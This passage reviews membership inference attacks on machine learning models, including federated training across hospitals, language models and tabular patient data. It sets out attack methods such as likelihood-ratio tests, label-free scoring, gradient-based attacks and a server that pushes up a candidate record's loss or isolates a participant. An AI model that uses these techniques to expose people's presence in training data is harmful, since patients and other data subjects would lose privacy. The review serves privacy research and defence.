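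Two papers on vertical federated learning make a similar-sounding claim for almost the opposite reason. *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (2020) states that membership inference "does not exist" in that setting. Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice*, call its impact "limited". Both claims concern attacks by the parties themselves, who learn the list of members when they match their customers. An outsider who queries the finished model does not have that list. *Practical Vertical Federated Learning with Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2022) proposes a design in which only one party holds the labels, and accepts that membership inference threatens the released models.

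Keeping labels with their owner can support a more limited claim. In *Decoupled Vertical Federated Learning for Practical Training on Vertically Partitioned Data*, Amalanshu, Sirvi and Inouye (2024) describe a method in which the label owner sends no gradients back to the other parties. They claim complete privacy only against attacks that use gradients.

### Four things an attacker needs

The argument is stronger if it does not depend on the candidate record alone. The attacks in the research literature typically draw on four things:

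1. the candidate record, meaning the person's features
2. the label attached to that record
3. similar data, to learn how the model answers for members and non-members
4. a view of the model or of the updates sent to train it.

An owner who denies an attacker all four rules out the attack. Researchers usually grant all four when they test a system. In *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026), for example, the attacker has the record and its label, trains a shadow model on fresh data from the same population, and can query the finished model at will. The attacker also knows the network's design and the training settings, but not which participant held the record. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* criticizes such assumptions, arguing that an attack becomes contrived if the attacker knows too much about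 the target beforehand.

Of the four, the attacker cannot do without a candidate record to test and a view of the model to provide evidence. The label and the similar data make the attack more accurate, but researchers have found substitutes for both. In joint training, participants normally receive the model, and in the basic form the server also receives their updates. Owners who rely on this argument are therefore depending mainly on the attacker lacking a candidate record.

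### Where a candidate record could come from

A hospital can keep its files in-house, but much of the information in them also exists elsewhere. The model in the hospital example uses age, test results and other medication. An insurer may have all of these from claims, and a former employer may have some of them from a medical check. A data broker may be able to infer a few from purchases. Another hospital may also have them if it treated the same patient.

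The organisations with the fullest copies of a patient's record often have the least to learn from an attack. An insurer that paid for the standard drug already knows that the patient has the infectious disease. If Hospital B treated the patient for the disease before the patient moved to Hospital A, Hospital B would learn from a successful attack only where the patient went next. The former employer could learn the most, because it may know an employee's age, blood tests and medication without knowing about the infection. But its copy is incomplete, and its blood tests come from an old check-up, while the training record contains those taken at the hospital.

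*Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* (2025) studies an attacker who knows only some of the features in a person's record, reconstructs the missing ones, and then looks for signs of membership. In its example, a local hospital that serves most of a small community trains a model on its diabetic patients to predict who will need readmission. An attacker who knows a few facts about a resident finds that she was in the training set and concludes that she very likely has diabetes. The paper reports that the attack worked in a test of this scenario. It also reports that reconstruction adds little once the attacker knows all the important features, because the others barely affect the model's loss.

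This result weakens the argument that an attacker must hold the whole record, since the attacker may need only the parts the model relies on most. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* is otherwise sceptical of membership inference as a measure of harm, but says the attack would become "far more concerning" if it worked with substantially less information about the person.

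### Other data about the same person

Suri, Kanani and colleagues (2022), in *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested an attacker who has none of the training records but does have other data about a person who may appear in them. They argue that this test better matches what real attackers want to know. For example, someone with photographs of an acquaintance usually wants to know whether a face-recognition company trained on any photographs of that person, not which ones it used.

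Suri and colleagues ran their main experiment on FEMNIST, a collection of digits and letters handwritten by 3,500 people. They made half of the writers members and scattered each member's images across 16 simulated organisations. They then used federated learning to train a joint model on half of each member's images and gave the attacker images from the other half. The attack computes the model's loss on each of a writer's images and counts how many of these losses fall below a threshold. A high count suggests that the model was trained on that person's handwriting. A variant for attackers who see the model after every round counts how often the total loss on the writer's images went down, but did only slightly better.

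The basic attack on the federated model recognised 89% of the members, and 79% of the writers it called members were members. Half of the writers were non-members, so these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 24% of them. Suri and colleagues mostly report the F1 score, which combines the share of members found with the share of claims that are correct. The federated model's score was 0.83, and scores in ordinary centralised training reached at least 0.85. These scores are less impressive given that an attacker would score 0.67 by calling everyone a member. The attack clearly works on average, but it wrongly flags non-members at a rate far above the 0.1% at which Carlini and colleagues recommend testing attacks.

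The attack did somewhat better with the exact training images, though the difference was smaller for the federated model than for the centralised one. Suri and colleagues also found that federated learning left the writers about as exposed as pooling all the images on one server, and that both left them more exposed than having each organisation train its own model. These experimental results directly support the view that a jointly trained model reveals its members wherever the data are kept.

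The attack failed on another data set. Suri and colleagues trained a model to predict the next letter in Shakespeare's plays and treated each of 660 characters as a person. The attack was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing, and only 51% of the time even with the exact training text. The characters use the alphabet in much the same way, so the model's loss was almost identical for members and non-members. Old records should therefore be useful to an attacker only when a person's records resemble one another and differ from other people's. Repeated blood tests from a patient with an unusual chronic condition might qualify. A healthy employee's old check-up would probably reveal little about the same person's records during a serious infection.

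### Attacks without the true label

The hospitals' label is whether the drug caused the serious side effect. A former employer is unlikely to know that, and Hospital A may never have told anyone. But the label has only two possible values, so the attacker can try both.

Take the likelihood-ratio attack, and suppose that shadow models trained without a certain patient give the side effect average log-odds of 0, which is an even chance. Training on the patient with the label "yes" raises the average to 3, and training with the label "no" lowers it to −3. The standard deviation is 1 in every case. The target model returns 2.5. These are the same distances as in the earlier example, so an attacker who knew that the label was "yes" would again get a likelihood ratio, Λ_yes, of about 20. For the label "no", the ratio Λ_no is exp(−12), or about 0.000006. An attacker who doesn't know the label weights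 each ratio by how likely that label is for this patient:

Λ = P(yes) × Λ_yes + P(no) × Λ_no ≈ 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.000006 ≈ 10.

Starting from even odds, the attacker is now 91% sure that the patient was a member, compared with 95% if the label were known. The calculation also shows that if the patient was a member, the side effect almost certainly occurred. The Texas hospital model had 100 possible labels, so each would get a smaller weight and the evidence would usually be weaker, unless the patient's features already narrowed the likely labels to a few.

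Other attacks use a score that does not need the true label. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* gives its attacker three scores, and only the loss requires the label. The other two are the highest probability in the model's answer and the entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. An answer of 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.06, and an answer of 60% and 40% has an entropy of 0.67. Models tend to be more certain about records they trained on, so low entropy suggests membership. But a non-member also looks like a member if the model is confidently wrong about it, an error that an attacker who knew the true label could avoid.

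Some models have no labels to hide. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes a joint analysis of donors' immune cells in which the raw data stay at each institution. The analysis produces a set of shared patterns, and the paper tests for membership by measuring how badly those patterns describe a donor:

r(x) = ‖(x − x̄) − (x − x̄)VVᵀ‖

Here x is the donor's measurements, x̄ is the average, and V contains the patterns. Suppose a donor differs from the average by 3 on one measurement and by 4 on another. A pattern that points in that direction leaves a remainder of 0, while a pattern that covers only the first measurement leaves 4. Donors who were in the analysis tend to have smaller remainders because the patterns were fitted to them.

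*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on a model that reveals only its predicted label, without any probabilities. The attack makes small changes to the candidate record and checks whether the prediction changes, because predictions tend to be more stable for members. It did as well as attacks that use confidence scores, so hiding the model's probabilities is a poor defence. The experiments do not show what happens when a hospital keeps the candidate's true label secret, because the attacker in them knows that label.

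An attacker who takes part in the training may also be able to recover the labels. According to *LEA*, the size or direction of each record's gradient can be enough to reveal its label when there are only two possible labels.

### Attacks without similar data

An attacker also needs to know how low a loss or how confident an answer must be to suggest that a record was used in training. Shadow models provide that threshold, but they require records that resemble the training data.

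Participants already have records whose membership they know. Bai and colleagues note that attackers in federated learning are mostly insiders, meaning the server or other participants. Hospital B knows that its own 100 patients are members of the joint model, and it can hold a few patients back from training to serve as known non-members. This will work less well if its patients differ greatly from Hospital A's. Suri and colleagues found that an attacker needs few such examples. Their threshold attack normally used 100 writers whose membership the attacker knew. With five, it still reached an F1 score of about 0.8, but with one it did little better than chance.

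Outsiders can infer membership with fewer resources than the original shadow-model attack assumed. *ML-Leaks* (2018) tested three attackers, each with fewer resources than the one before. The first has data from the same population as the training set but trains only one shadow model. The second has no data from that population and trains its shadow model on a different data set. The third has no shadow model and checks whether the highest probability in the target's answer is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the attacker can query the model with random inputs, which are almost certainly non-members. Attackers who lack data can also use Shokri and colleagues' method of generating records by querying the target, at least when the records are simple. The attackers in the 2025 NIST soybean exercise also had no shadow data.

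*Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020), a survey, concludes that the relaxed attacks in *ML-Leaks* require fewer resources without becoming much less effective. That was a reasonable reading of the average results available in 2020, but Carlini and colleagues later showed that an attack that performs well on average can fail to find any members at a low false-positive rate. An attacker with no similar data may therefore do well on average but be unable to identify any member with confidence.

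Theory suggests that the amount of similar data can matter enormously. Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, studied an attacker who sees only the average of n people's measurements with random noise added. The noise has size ρ, relative to the natural spread of each measurement. They proved that an attacker who does not know how the measurements vary in the population may need on the order of

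n + n²ρ²

reference records to do even slightly better than guessing. For 400 patients and ρ = 0.5, this is 400 + 160,000 × 0.25 = 40,400 records, about 100 times as many as the hospitals used. More measurements per patient do not reduce the number.

An attacker who already knows how much each measurement varies and how the measurements move together needs far fewer records. The number is on the order of n or 1/ρ², whichever is smaller, provided that there are enough measurements per patient. In this example, that is 4 records. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so they give only a rough scale. Even if a hospital keeps 40,400 similar patient files from an attacker, it can do little to hide general medical knowledge of how blood tests vary.

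Haghifam and colleagues conclude that tests using existing attacks might miss members that a better-informed attacker with a better method would find. Existing attacks use roughly as many reference records as the training set contains and cannot benefit from many more. The proof concerns noisy averages, not neural networks, so it is unclear how much this matters for a model like the hospitals'.

In the most extreme case, the attacker knows every other person's record in the data. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) considers this realistic for some health and demographic studies, where outsiders may have nearly complete knowledge of the population. Suppose the hospitals publish the exact average age of their 400 patients, 51.25, and an attacker knows that the ages of 399 of them add up to 20,437. All 400 ages add up to 20,500, so the last patient is 63. This rules out a candidate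 aged 58, while a candidate aged 63 could be the patient. If the hospitals publish several exact averages, a candidate is very unlikely to match them all by coincidence. The attacker needs no shadow models or reference records for this.

### An attacker with no candidate at all

Gu and colleagues' argument does establish that an attacker with no information about any patient needs a different attack, and often a harder one.

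An attacker who doesn't have the records could guess them. If each record consisted only of an age between 0 and 99, one of two sexes, and ten yes-or-no test results, the attacker could test all 204,800 possible records. If the attack matched LiRA's performance on CIFAR-10, it would detect 8.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Assuming that rate also held for made-up records, the attack would find about 34 of the 400 members and wrongly flag about 204 other combinations. Six out of seven claims would be wrong, and the correct ones would have no names attached. Real records are usually much longer. Those in the Texas data set have 6,170 yes-or-no features, so the number of possible records has more than 1,800 digits.

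The attacker's other option is to reconstruct records from what they can see. Gu and colleagues noted in 2018 that reconstruction from a finished model worked for decision trees and shallow networks but remained an open problem for deep ones. The messages exchanged during training can reveal more. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that attackers can reconstruct private inputs from the intermediate outputs and gradients, and Bai and colleagues say the same about the updates in federated learning.

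An attacker who recovers a training record from these messages doesn't need to test whether it was a member, but still has to work out whose record it is. That again requires outside information about the patient.

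## The view that membership inference is weak in most realistic settings

An attacker who has the candidate record, knows its label and can inspect the whole model may still learn very little about whether the model was trained on that record. Some researchers think this is the usual outcome, whether the developer collected the training data in one place or left them with their owners.

In *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2020) tested attacks on image classifiers under conditions that strongly favored the attacker. The attacker could see the model's parameters and already knew, for up to 80% of the images, whether they were in the training data. An attack based on the model's confidence was right 50% and 51% of the time against two models trained on ImageNet. Against three models trained on CIFAR-100, it was right 62% to 74% of the time, but it wrongly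 flagged 39% to 65% of the non-members.

The attack did badly because correctly classified members and non-members looked much the same. One CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 99.1% on the training images it got right and 98.0% on the new images it got right. Much of the signal the attack detected came from models making more mistakes on new images. Labeling every correctly classified image a member beat the trained attack on two of the three CIFAR-100 models.

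Rezaei and Liu concluded that accurate attacks would need a "new revolutionary approach". LiRA appeared the following year and identified over a quarter of the members of a CIFAR-100 model while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members. Rezaei and Liu's own results also include an exception, a gradient-based attack on one CIFAR-100 model that was right about 70% of the time on correctly classified images and wrongly flagged only about 6% of non-members. So how closely members and non-members resemble each other depends partly on which signal the attacker measures.

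### When few of the candidates are members

Rezaei and Liu's other argument applies to any attack. They ran the same attack on the same CIFAR-100 model and changed only the ratio of members to non-members among the test images. With five members for every non-member, 87% of the images the attack labeled as members were members. With equal numbers the figure was 58%, and with five non-members for every member it was 21%.

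Bayes' rule explains the drop:

odds after the attack = likelihood ratio × odds before the attack

In the LiRA example, a likelihood ratio of 20 raised an attacker's estimate of the probability of membership from 50% to 95%. An attacker who started at 1% would reach only 17%, because odds of 1/99 become 20/99. Getting from 1% to 95% would take a likelihood ratio of 1,881.

Counting people gives the same answer. Suppose the two hospitals' 400 patients live in a region with 40,000 adults, and an attack finds 20% of members with a false-positive rate of 1%. An attacker who tests everyone will flag 80 members and 396 non-members, so about five out of six people flagged are not members.

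A real attacker might start from much better odds than 1%, for instance after seeing someone in Hospital A's waiting room. But because everyone in this training set has the disease, an attacker who sees a 50% chance that someone is in the set must already see at least a 50% chance that they have the disease, and so would learn less from confirming membership. The attackers who could learn the most start from low odds, so they need the strongest evidence.

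This argument is sound for accusations, but a patient can be harmed by suspicion alone. A former employer whose estimate of the chance of infection rises from 1% to 17% still doesn't know that the person is infected, but may decide not to rehire them. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* requires near-perfect precision for a real threat, which seems too strict for cases like this.

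### Test groups that differ by date or topic

Some reported successes come from faulty tests, and the clearest examples involve large language models. In pretraining, the long first phase of their training, these models learn from a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers usually report an attack's AUC, the probability that it scores a random member above a random non-member. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect attack has 1.

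Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five attacks on models of up to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte text collection. Members came from the Pile's training portion and non-members from its test portion, so both groups had the same sources and dates. No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on six of the seven sources. On the seventh, computer code, the highest AUC was 0.72.

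Earlier papers had reported AUCs above 0.7 for pretrained models, but they took members from before the model's training cutoff and non-members from after it. Duan and colleagues tried the same design with Wikipedia, using articles from before March 2020 as members and articles created since August 2023 as non-members. The best attack's AUC against the largest model rose from 0.58 to 0.80. Newer articles contain new names and events and share fewer phrases with the training text, so the attack could succeed partly by telling old articles from new ones. Duan and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier experiments exactly, and they leave open how much of the earlier success this difference in dates explains.

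A hospital could make the same mistake when it audits its own model. If it used last year's patients as members and this year's as non-members, and had replaced its blood analyser in between, the attack would look stronger than it is.

Differences in topic are just as misleading. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of 13 scientific papers with posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The model had trained on none of these papers or posts, yet the test classified the papers as members more than 99.9% of the time. The model had trained on other scientific papers, which made all such papers more predictable to it.

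To remove these differences, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, matched members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. A classifier that saw only the words of each text then did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50. They ran 18 attacks on models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the best average AUC was 0.68. When they deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs moved by as much as 0.42. The attacks did best on curated mathematics problems. On average, they improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off.

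### Strong attacks on pretrained models

Low scores could also mean that the attacks are poor. Most attacks on language models don't use shadow models, because training even one copy of a large model takes a lot of compute. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 smaller models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web pages and ran LiRA with 128 shadow models. When models were trained on each page once, as is common for large models, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70.

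Even the attack's most confident predictions were often wrong. Half of the candidate pages were members, as were 713 of the 1,000 pages with the highest scores against one model. This is a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, which would raise the probability that a page is a member from 1% to only 2.4%. For many pages, the classification was close to chance and could change with the order of the training data.

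Training one model for ten passes over the data raised the attack's AUC from 0.57 to 0.80. However, the extra passes did not always help the attacker identify members with confidence, because at the lowest false-positive rates the attack sometimes found fewer members after later passes than after earlier ones.

Banaei and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled test so far. The Allen Institute for AI had published a language model with 1 billion parameters, along with its training data and the order in which the model saw them. The researchers repeated the last 50 billion tokens of its pretraining and swapped in documents of their own. They had sorted these into 7,814 pairs of similar documents, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair went into training. For comparison they used the institute's own model, which had trained on the same data in the same order except for the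 swaps. This was a better comparison model than any real attacker would have.

The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the model saw the member once. In 85% of these pairs, training raised the probability of the member's text more than that of its partner, so a single exposure clearly leaves a trace, but the trace is seldom enough to identify the document. With one threshold for all documents, the attack found 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. If half the candidates are members, 79% of the documents it flags are members. That share falls to 17% when 5% of candidates are members, and to 0.8% when 0.2% are.

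Training on a document has a small effect on its score compared with everything else that changes it. Adding scientific papers to the training data raised the log-probability of other scientific papers, which the model never saw, by 0.042 per token. Training on a paper itself added only about 0.023. Later training also weakens the effect, and documents the model trained on early in the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end.

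Duan and colleagues offer similar reasons for the weak results on the Pile: the training set is enormous, the model passes over it about once, and ordinary documents share many phrases. On average, over 30% of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia document outside the training set also appeared in the training data. Such a document counts as a non-member even though the model has seen much of its wording.

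### Exposed records that the averages hide

Banaei and colleagues' overall figure of 3.8% doesn't show how much the attack's success varied by kind of document. When they set a separate threshold for each kind, the attack found 52% of the Stack Exchange posts but 5.5% of the full scientific papers, at the same false-positive rate. Short, formulaic posts vary less in how predictable they are, so a small change is easier to notice. A discharge summary written from a template may resemble a short post more than a scientific paper, though the experiment didn't test medical text.

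Repetition matters even more. In this comparison, the attack found 6% of the scientific papers used once in training, 14% of those used twice, 41% of those used four times and 79% of those used eight times. The last figure is rough because it rests on about 100 pairs and a single non-member set the threshold. Patients could be exposed in this way if staff copy their notes forward from visit to visit.

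An attacker with several documents can also combine them. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that attacks on language models work only when the attacker tests multiple documents together. Banaei and colleagues found that 13 matched pairs gave their test an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the set, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The test took 87 pairs when they used a weaker comparison model, which was an earlier published version of the same model. Combining documents helps a publisher who suspects that a developer used its archive. It could also help someone with a large file on one patient, if they had similar files on non-members for comparison.

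Fine-tuning exposes members much more than pretraining does. A developer fine-tunes a finished model by training it further on a smaller, specialised collection, often with several passes. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) tested an attack on GPT-2, an older and fairly small language model, after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. The attack looks at the tokens that the model predicts wrongly, because a model that trained on the text often still gives the right token a raised probability. It found 66.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, against 17.5% for the best earlier attack, and needed no shadow models. Hospitals that want a language model for clinical notes would probably fine-tune an existing one, so this result is closer to their case than the results on pretraining.

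Dividing the true-positive rate by the false-positive rate gives the likelihood ratio of a "member" verdict, so the attacks can be compared at two starting probabilities:

| Attack and target | Members found / non-members flagged | Probability of membership after a "member" verdict, starting at 50% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence attack on a CIFAR-100 model (Rezaei and Liu) | 87% / 65% | 57% | 1.3% |
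| Document seen once in pretraining (Banaei and colleagues) | 3.8% / 1% | 79% | 3.7% |
| Scientific paper seen eight times (Banaei and colleagues) | 79% / 1% | 99% | 44% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 (Ilić and colleagues) | 66.3% / 1% | 99% | 40% |
| LiRA on a CIFAR-10 model (Carlini and colleagues) | 8.4% / 0.1% | 99% | 46% |

No attack in the table raises the probability of membership from 1% to close to certainty. But the last three raise it at least 40-fold, and an attacker who can require a lower false-positive rate may do even better for a few people.

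Weak membership inference also doesn't prove that a model leaks little. Duan and colleagues replaced a single token in training documents with a random one, and the attack nearly always classed the altered documents as non-members. Someone who tested a slightly different copy of a patient's note would therefore get a "non-member" result, even though the model had trained on almost all of the note's text.

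### Small tables of patient records

Hospitals mostly train models on tabular data. *SoK: Challenges in Tabular Membership Inference Attacks* (Pêra, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) tested six attacks, including versions of LiRA and RMIA, on nine tabular data sets and six types of model. Three of the data sets were medical, with 318 gallstone patients, 417 cirrhosis patients and 2,671 Covid patients. In ordinary centralised training, full LiRA had average AUCs between 0.48 and 0.59, with 0.59 on cirrhosis and 0.52 on gallstones. Overfitting didn't always help the attacker. On one data set, a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, was over 40 percentage points more accurate on its training data than on test data, but full LiRA's AUC against it was 0.51.

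This is the best evidence for the sceptical view in a situation like the hospitals', but it has weaknesses. The gallstone test had only about 40 non-members, so a single false alarm gives a false-positive rate of 2.5%, and the experiment provides very little information about performance at 1%. Some attacks also had average AUCs of about 0.39. An attacker could do better than guessing against those models by reversing the attack's predictions, which suggests that there was a signal but the attack interpreted it the wrong way round.

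A much simpler attack did better in some cases. On a data set of people's visits to locations, a boosted-tree model correctly classified all of its training records and 58.7% of the others. Calling every correctly classified record a member would therefore find all the members and wrongly flag 58.7% of non-members, an advantage of 0.41. Pêra and colleagues themselves warn that weak attacks can create a false sense of privacy.

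The paper also looks at patients with a unique combination of details such as age, gender and length of hospital stay. Among these patients, one attack on the Covid data flagged 99.7% of the members, even though its average AUC on that data set was 0.48. The paper treats this as a clear sign of vulnerability. But it gives no false-positive rate for the unique records, and an attack that called every patient a member would have flagged 100% of the members. The 99.7% figure therefore doesn't show that unusual patients are at greater risk, though they may well be, as LiRA's results on unusual images suggest.

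The medical tables in this review have few records, but they also have few features, only 17 to 38 compared with thousands in the Texas hospital records. Joint medical projects often exist because no single hospital has enough patients with a condition, and many of them use genetic data or scans. Those projects would combine few records with many features, the same conditions that made the soybean models in the NIST exercise vulnerable. The low scores on the review's tables are therefore poor evidence about such projects.

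### Good generalisation and data that stay home

Duan, Hayes, Banaei, Shi and their colleagues all attacked models whose developers had gathered the training data in one place. Membership inference was weak there because each document had little influence on the model, and keeping the data with their owners played no part. The designers of a federated system can use these results only if they test their own model and show that it generalises as well as those models did. A model trained by two hospitals with 400 patients and many passes over the data could easily fail that test, even if no records left either hospital.

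Gu and colleagues' claim needs evidence that the attack fails because the records stayed with their owner, for example because nobody outside could obtain a candidate record. An experiment that gives the attacker the candidate records can't provide that evidence, though it can test whether federated training by itself makes the finished model harder to attack.

Pêra and colleagues compared centralised and federated training, using three participants and an outside attacker who saw only the finished model. For neural networks and logistic regression, the attacks stayed close to guessing under both. For boosted trees, federated training made the attacks less successful, but it also made the models much worse. On a data set of shopping records, the models' accuracy fell from 100% to 39% on the training records and from 84% to 31% on new ones. An attacker can learn little about the training records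 from a model that has learned so little about them, and a developer could get the same protection by training a similarly poor model on pooled data.

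## What the updates sent in federated training reveal

The outside attacker in Pêra and colleagues' comparison saw only the finished model. The server and the participants can run any attack that works on a finished model, but the server also has every owner's updates, and the participants have every earlier version of the joint model. How much this extra evidence helps depends mostly on how many records each update combines and on whether the attacker only watches or also interferes with training.

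### Words in the embedding layer

The simplest leak occurs in models that process text. The first layer of such a model, the embedding layer, is a table with one row of numbers for each word in the vocabulary. The model uses only the rows for the words in a batch. Changing any other row would not change the loss, so the gradient for that row is zero. Anyone who sees the update from one batch can therefore list the words in it.

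Suppose Hospital A trains on a batch of two notes, "rash after dose" and "no fever". The rows for these five words get non-zero gradients, and the row for "nausea" gets zeros. Hospital B can conclude that the note "nausea after dose" was not in the batch. The note "fever after dose" was not in the batch either, but it passes the test because each of its words appears in one of the two notes.

Melis and colleagues turned this into a membership inference attack. The attacking participant subtracts its own contribution from each joint update, lists the words that remain, and calls a candidate record a member if all its words appear together in at least one list. The attack needs no shadow models or label. It never misses a member, but its false positives increase with batch size because a longer list of words covers more candidates.

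In the tests, two participants exchanged gradients after every batch. On health-related Yelp reviews, 92% of the records that the attack called members really were members when each batch held 32 reviews, and 62% when each held 512. On location histories, where places take the role of words, this precision fell from 99% with 100 people per batch to 62% with 2,000. If half the tested records were members and the attack flagged all of them, a precision of 62% means that it also flagged about 61% of the non-members.

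A smaller vocabulary also weakens the attack, but it makes the model worse. When Melis and colleagues cut the location model's vocabulary from 30,000 places to 1,000, the attack's precision fell from 0.91 to 0.52, and the model's AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. On student essays and reviews, cutting the vocabulary from 4,000 words to 500 lowered the attack's precision from 0.94 to 0.82 and the model's AUC from 0.91 to 0.84.

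In McMahan and colleagues' version of federated learning, a hospital usually trains on many batches before it sends an update. The update then reveals the combined vocabulary of all the notes the hospital used. Most ordinary notes contain only words from that vocabulary, so they would pass the membership test whether or not the hospital had trained on them. The update could still reveal that some patient's note mentioned a rare drug.

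### The gradient on a candidate record

*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2019) introduces an attack that doesn't depend on words or small batches. It works because training pushes the gradient of the loss on each member towards zero. In the last layer of a model with two possible answers, for example, the gradient is the model's error multiplied by the layer's inputs. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for a member and 0.70 for a similar non-member, the errors are 0.05 and 0.30, so the non-member's gradient is about six times as large.

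The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker saves several versions of the model. A server can save the versions that one target participant uploads, while a participant can save only the joint versions.
2. The attacker runs the candidate record through each version and computes the outputs of the layers, the loss, and the gradient of the loss for each layer's parameters.
3. A neural network takes all these numbers, together with the candidate's label, and returns a single membership score.

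The attacker trains this network on records whose membership is already known. In the federated tests, the attacker knew half of the target's training set, such as 4,000 of a participant's 8,000 Texas hospital records. A real server would rarely know that much. Nasr and colleagues also built a version for attackers who know no members. It sorts records into two groups and labels the group with smaller gradients as members. Against finished models, it was nearly as accurate, at 66.3% on the Texas records compared with 68.3% for the attack trained on known members.

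In the federated tests, four participants sent their parameters to the server after each pass over their data, and the attacker used those from five passes. Half the tested records were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The first two rows of the table are for models trained in one place. AlexNet and DenseNet are image classifier designs.

| Attacker | CIFAR-100, AlexNet | CIFAR-100, DenseNet | Texas hospital records | Shopping records |
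|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, finished model's answers | 74.2% | 67.7% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| Outsider, finished model's gradients | 75.1% | 74.3% | 68.3% | 73.4% |
| Participant who watches | 73.1% | 72.2% | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Participant who raises the loss | 76.3% | 76.7% | 66.4% | 69.8% |
| Server that watches | 85.1% | 79.2% | 66.4% | 72.4% |
| Server that raises the loss | 88.2% | 82.1% | 69.5% | 75.4% |
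| Server that isolates the target | 89.0% | 84.3% | 69.3% | 75.3% |
| Server that does both | 92.1% | 87.3% | 71.7% | 82.5% |

On images, a server that only watched inferred membership clearly better than an outsider with the finished model. On the hospital and shopping records, the server did slightly worse than an outsider who had the parameters, and a participant who only watched did worse than that outsider in every comparison. Nasr and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on these records to averaging, which reduces each party's effect on the joint model. The larger training set may also have lowered accuracy. The Texas model trained in one place used 10,000 records, while the four participants together used 32,000, which should leave each patient with less influence.

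As averages, these figures also don't show whether a server could identify any patient with confidence.

### Raising the loss and isolating a participant

Everyone who takes part in federated training can change the model as well as observe it. Nasr and colleagues used this to test candidates directly. Training moves the parameters W against the gradient in order to lower the loss. The attacker moves them along the gradient of the loss on the candidate x, which raises it:

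W ← W + γ × (gradient of the loss on x)

Here γ sets the size of the push. Suppose the loss on a patient's record is 0.3 and the attacker pushes it up to 0.9. If the record is in Hospital A's training set, the hospital's next round of training will tend to lower the loss again, perhaps to 0.4. If the record is in nobody's training set, the loss will stay closer to 0.9. The attacker repeats the push every round, and the difference between members and non-members grows. Nasr and colleagues did this to 200 candidate records at once, half of them members.

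Averaging weakens the changes a participant makes to the joint model. Hospital B holds 100 of the 400 records, so only a quarter of its change remains after averaging. A server can alter the model after this step, so averaging doesn't weaken its changes.

A server can also isolate a participant by withholding the joint model, so that the participant unknowingly trains alone from its own parameters. The participant's model then retains more about its own records. Isolation alone raised the server's attack accuracy on AlexNet from 85.1% to 89.0%, and combining it with raising the loss brought accuracy to 92.1%. Hospitals could catch a server doing this by comparing the models they receive, which should be identical.

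More recent attacks by participants are stronger. *Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested several on Texas hospital records, divided at random among the participants. An attacker who only watched was right 64% of the time, one who raised the loss was right 83% of the time, and one who used the paper's own method of crafting harmful updates was right 90% of the time. Some servers take the median of the updates instead of the average, so that no single participant can pull the model far. Against the median, the paper's method was still right 91% of the time. Mo and colleagues also propose a defence, but say it reduces the attack's impact only "to a degree".

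*Perfectly Accurate Membership Inference by a Dishonest Central Server in Federated Learning* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2022) gives the server still more freedom. The server exploits the ReLU function, which many networks apply between layers. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A unit that outputs zero for a record contributes nothing to the gradient. By choosing the parameters, the server can therefore influence which records affect the update. With a single training step, the attack identified one image among thousands with perfect accuracy. It occasionally seemed to fail, which led Pichler and colleagues to discover that the image collections contained duplicates.

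This result shows that keeping records with their owners offers little protection from a server that departs from the agreed training procedure. Many other papers assume an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the procedure and only analyzes what it receives. Hospitals that run the server or can inspect its code may reasonably make the same assumption.

### Following a record over many rounds

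An honest-but-curious server can still keep every update. In their 2024 survey, Bai and colleagues divide attacks on federated learning into those that examine updates and those that follow trends during training. Trend attacks rely on a member's loss usually falling further than a non-member's. If two patients' records both start with a loss of 0.7, and after 100 rounds one has a loss of 0.1 and the other 0.4, the first is more likely to be a member. Tracking the loss over time also helps the attacker account for a record's difficulty, since an easy record has a low loss from the beginning.

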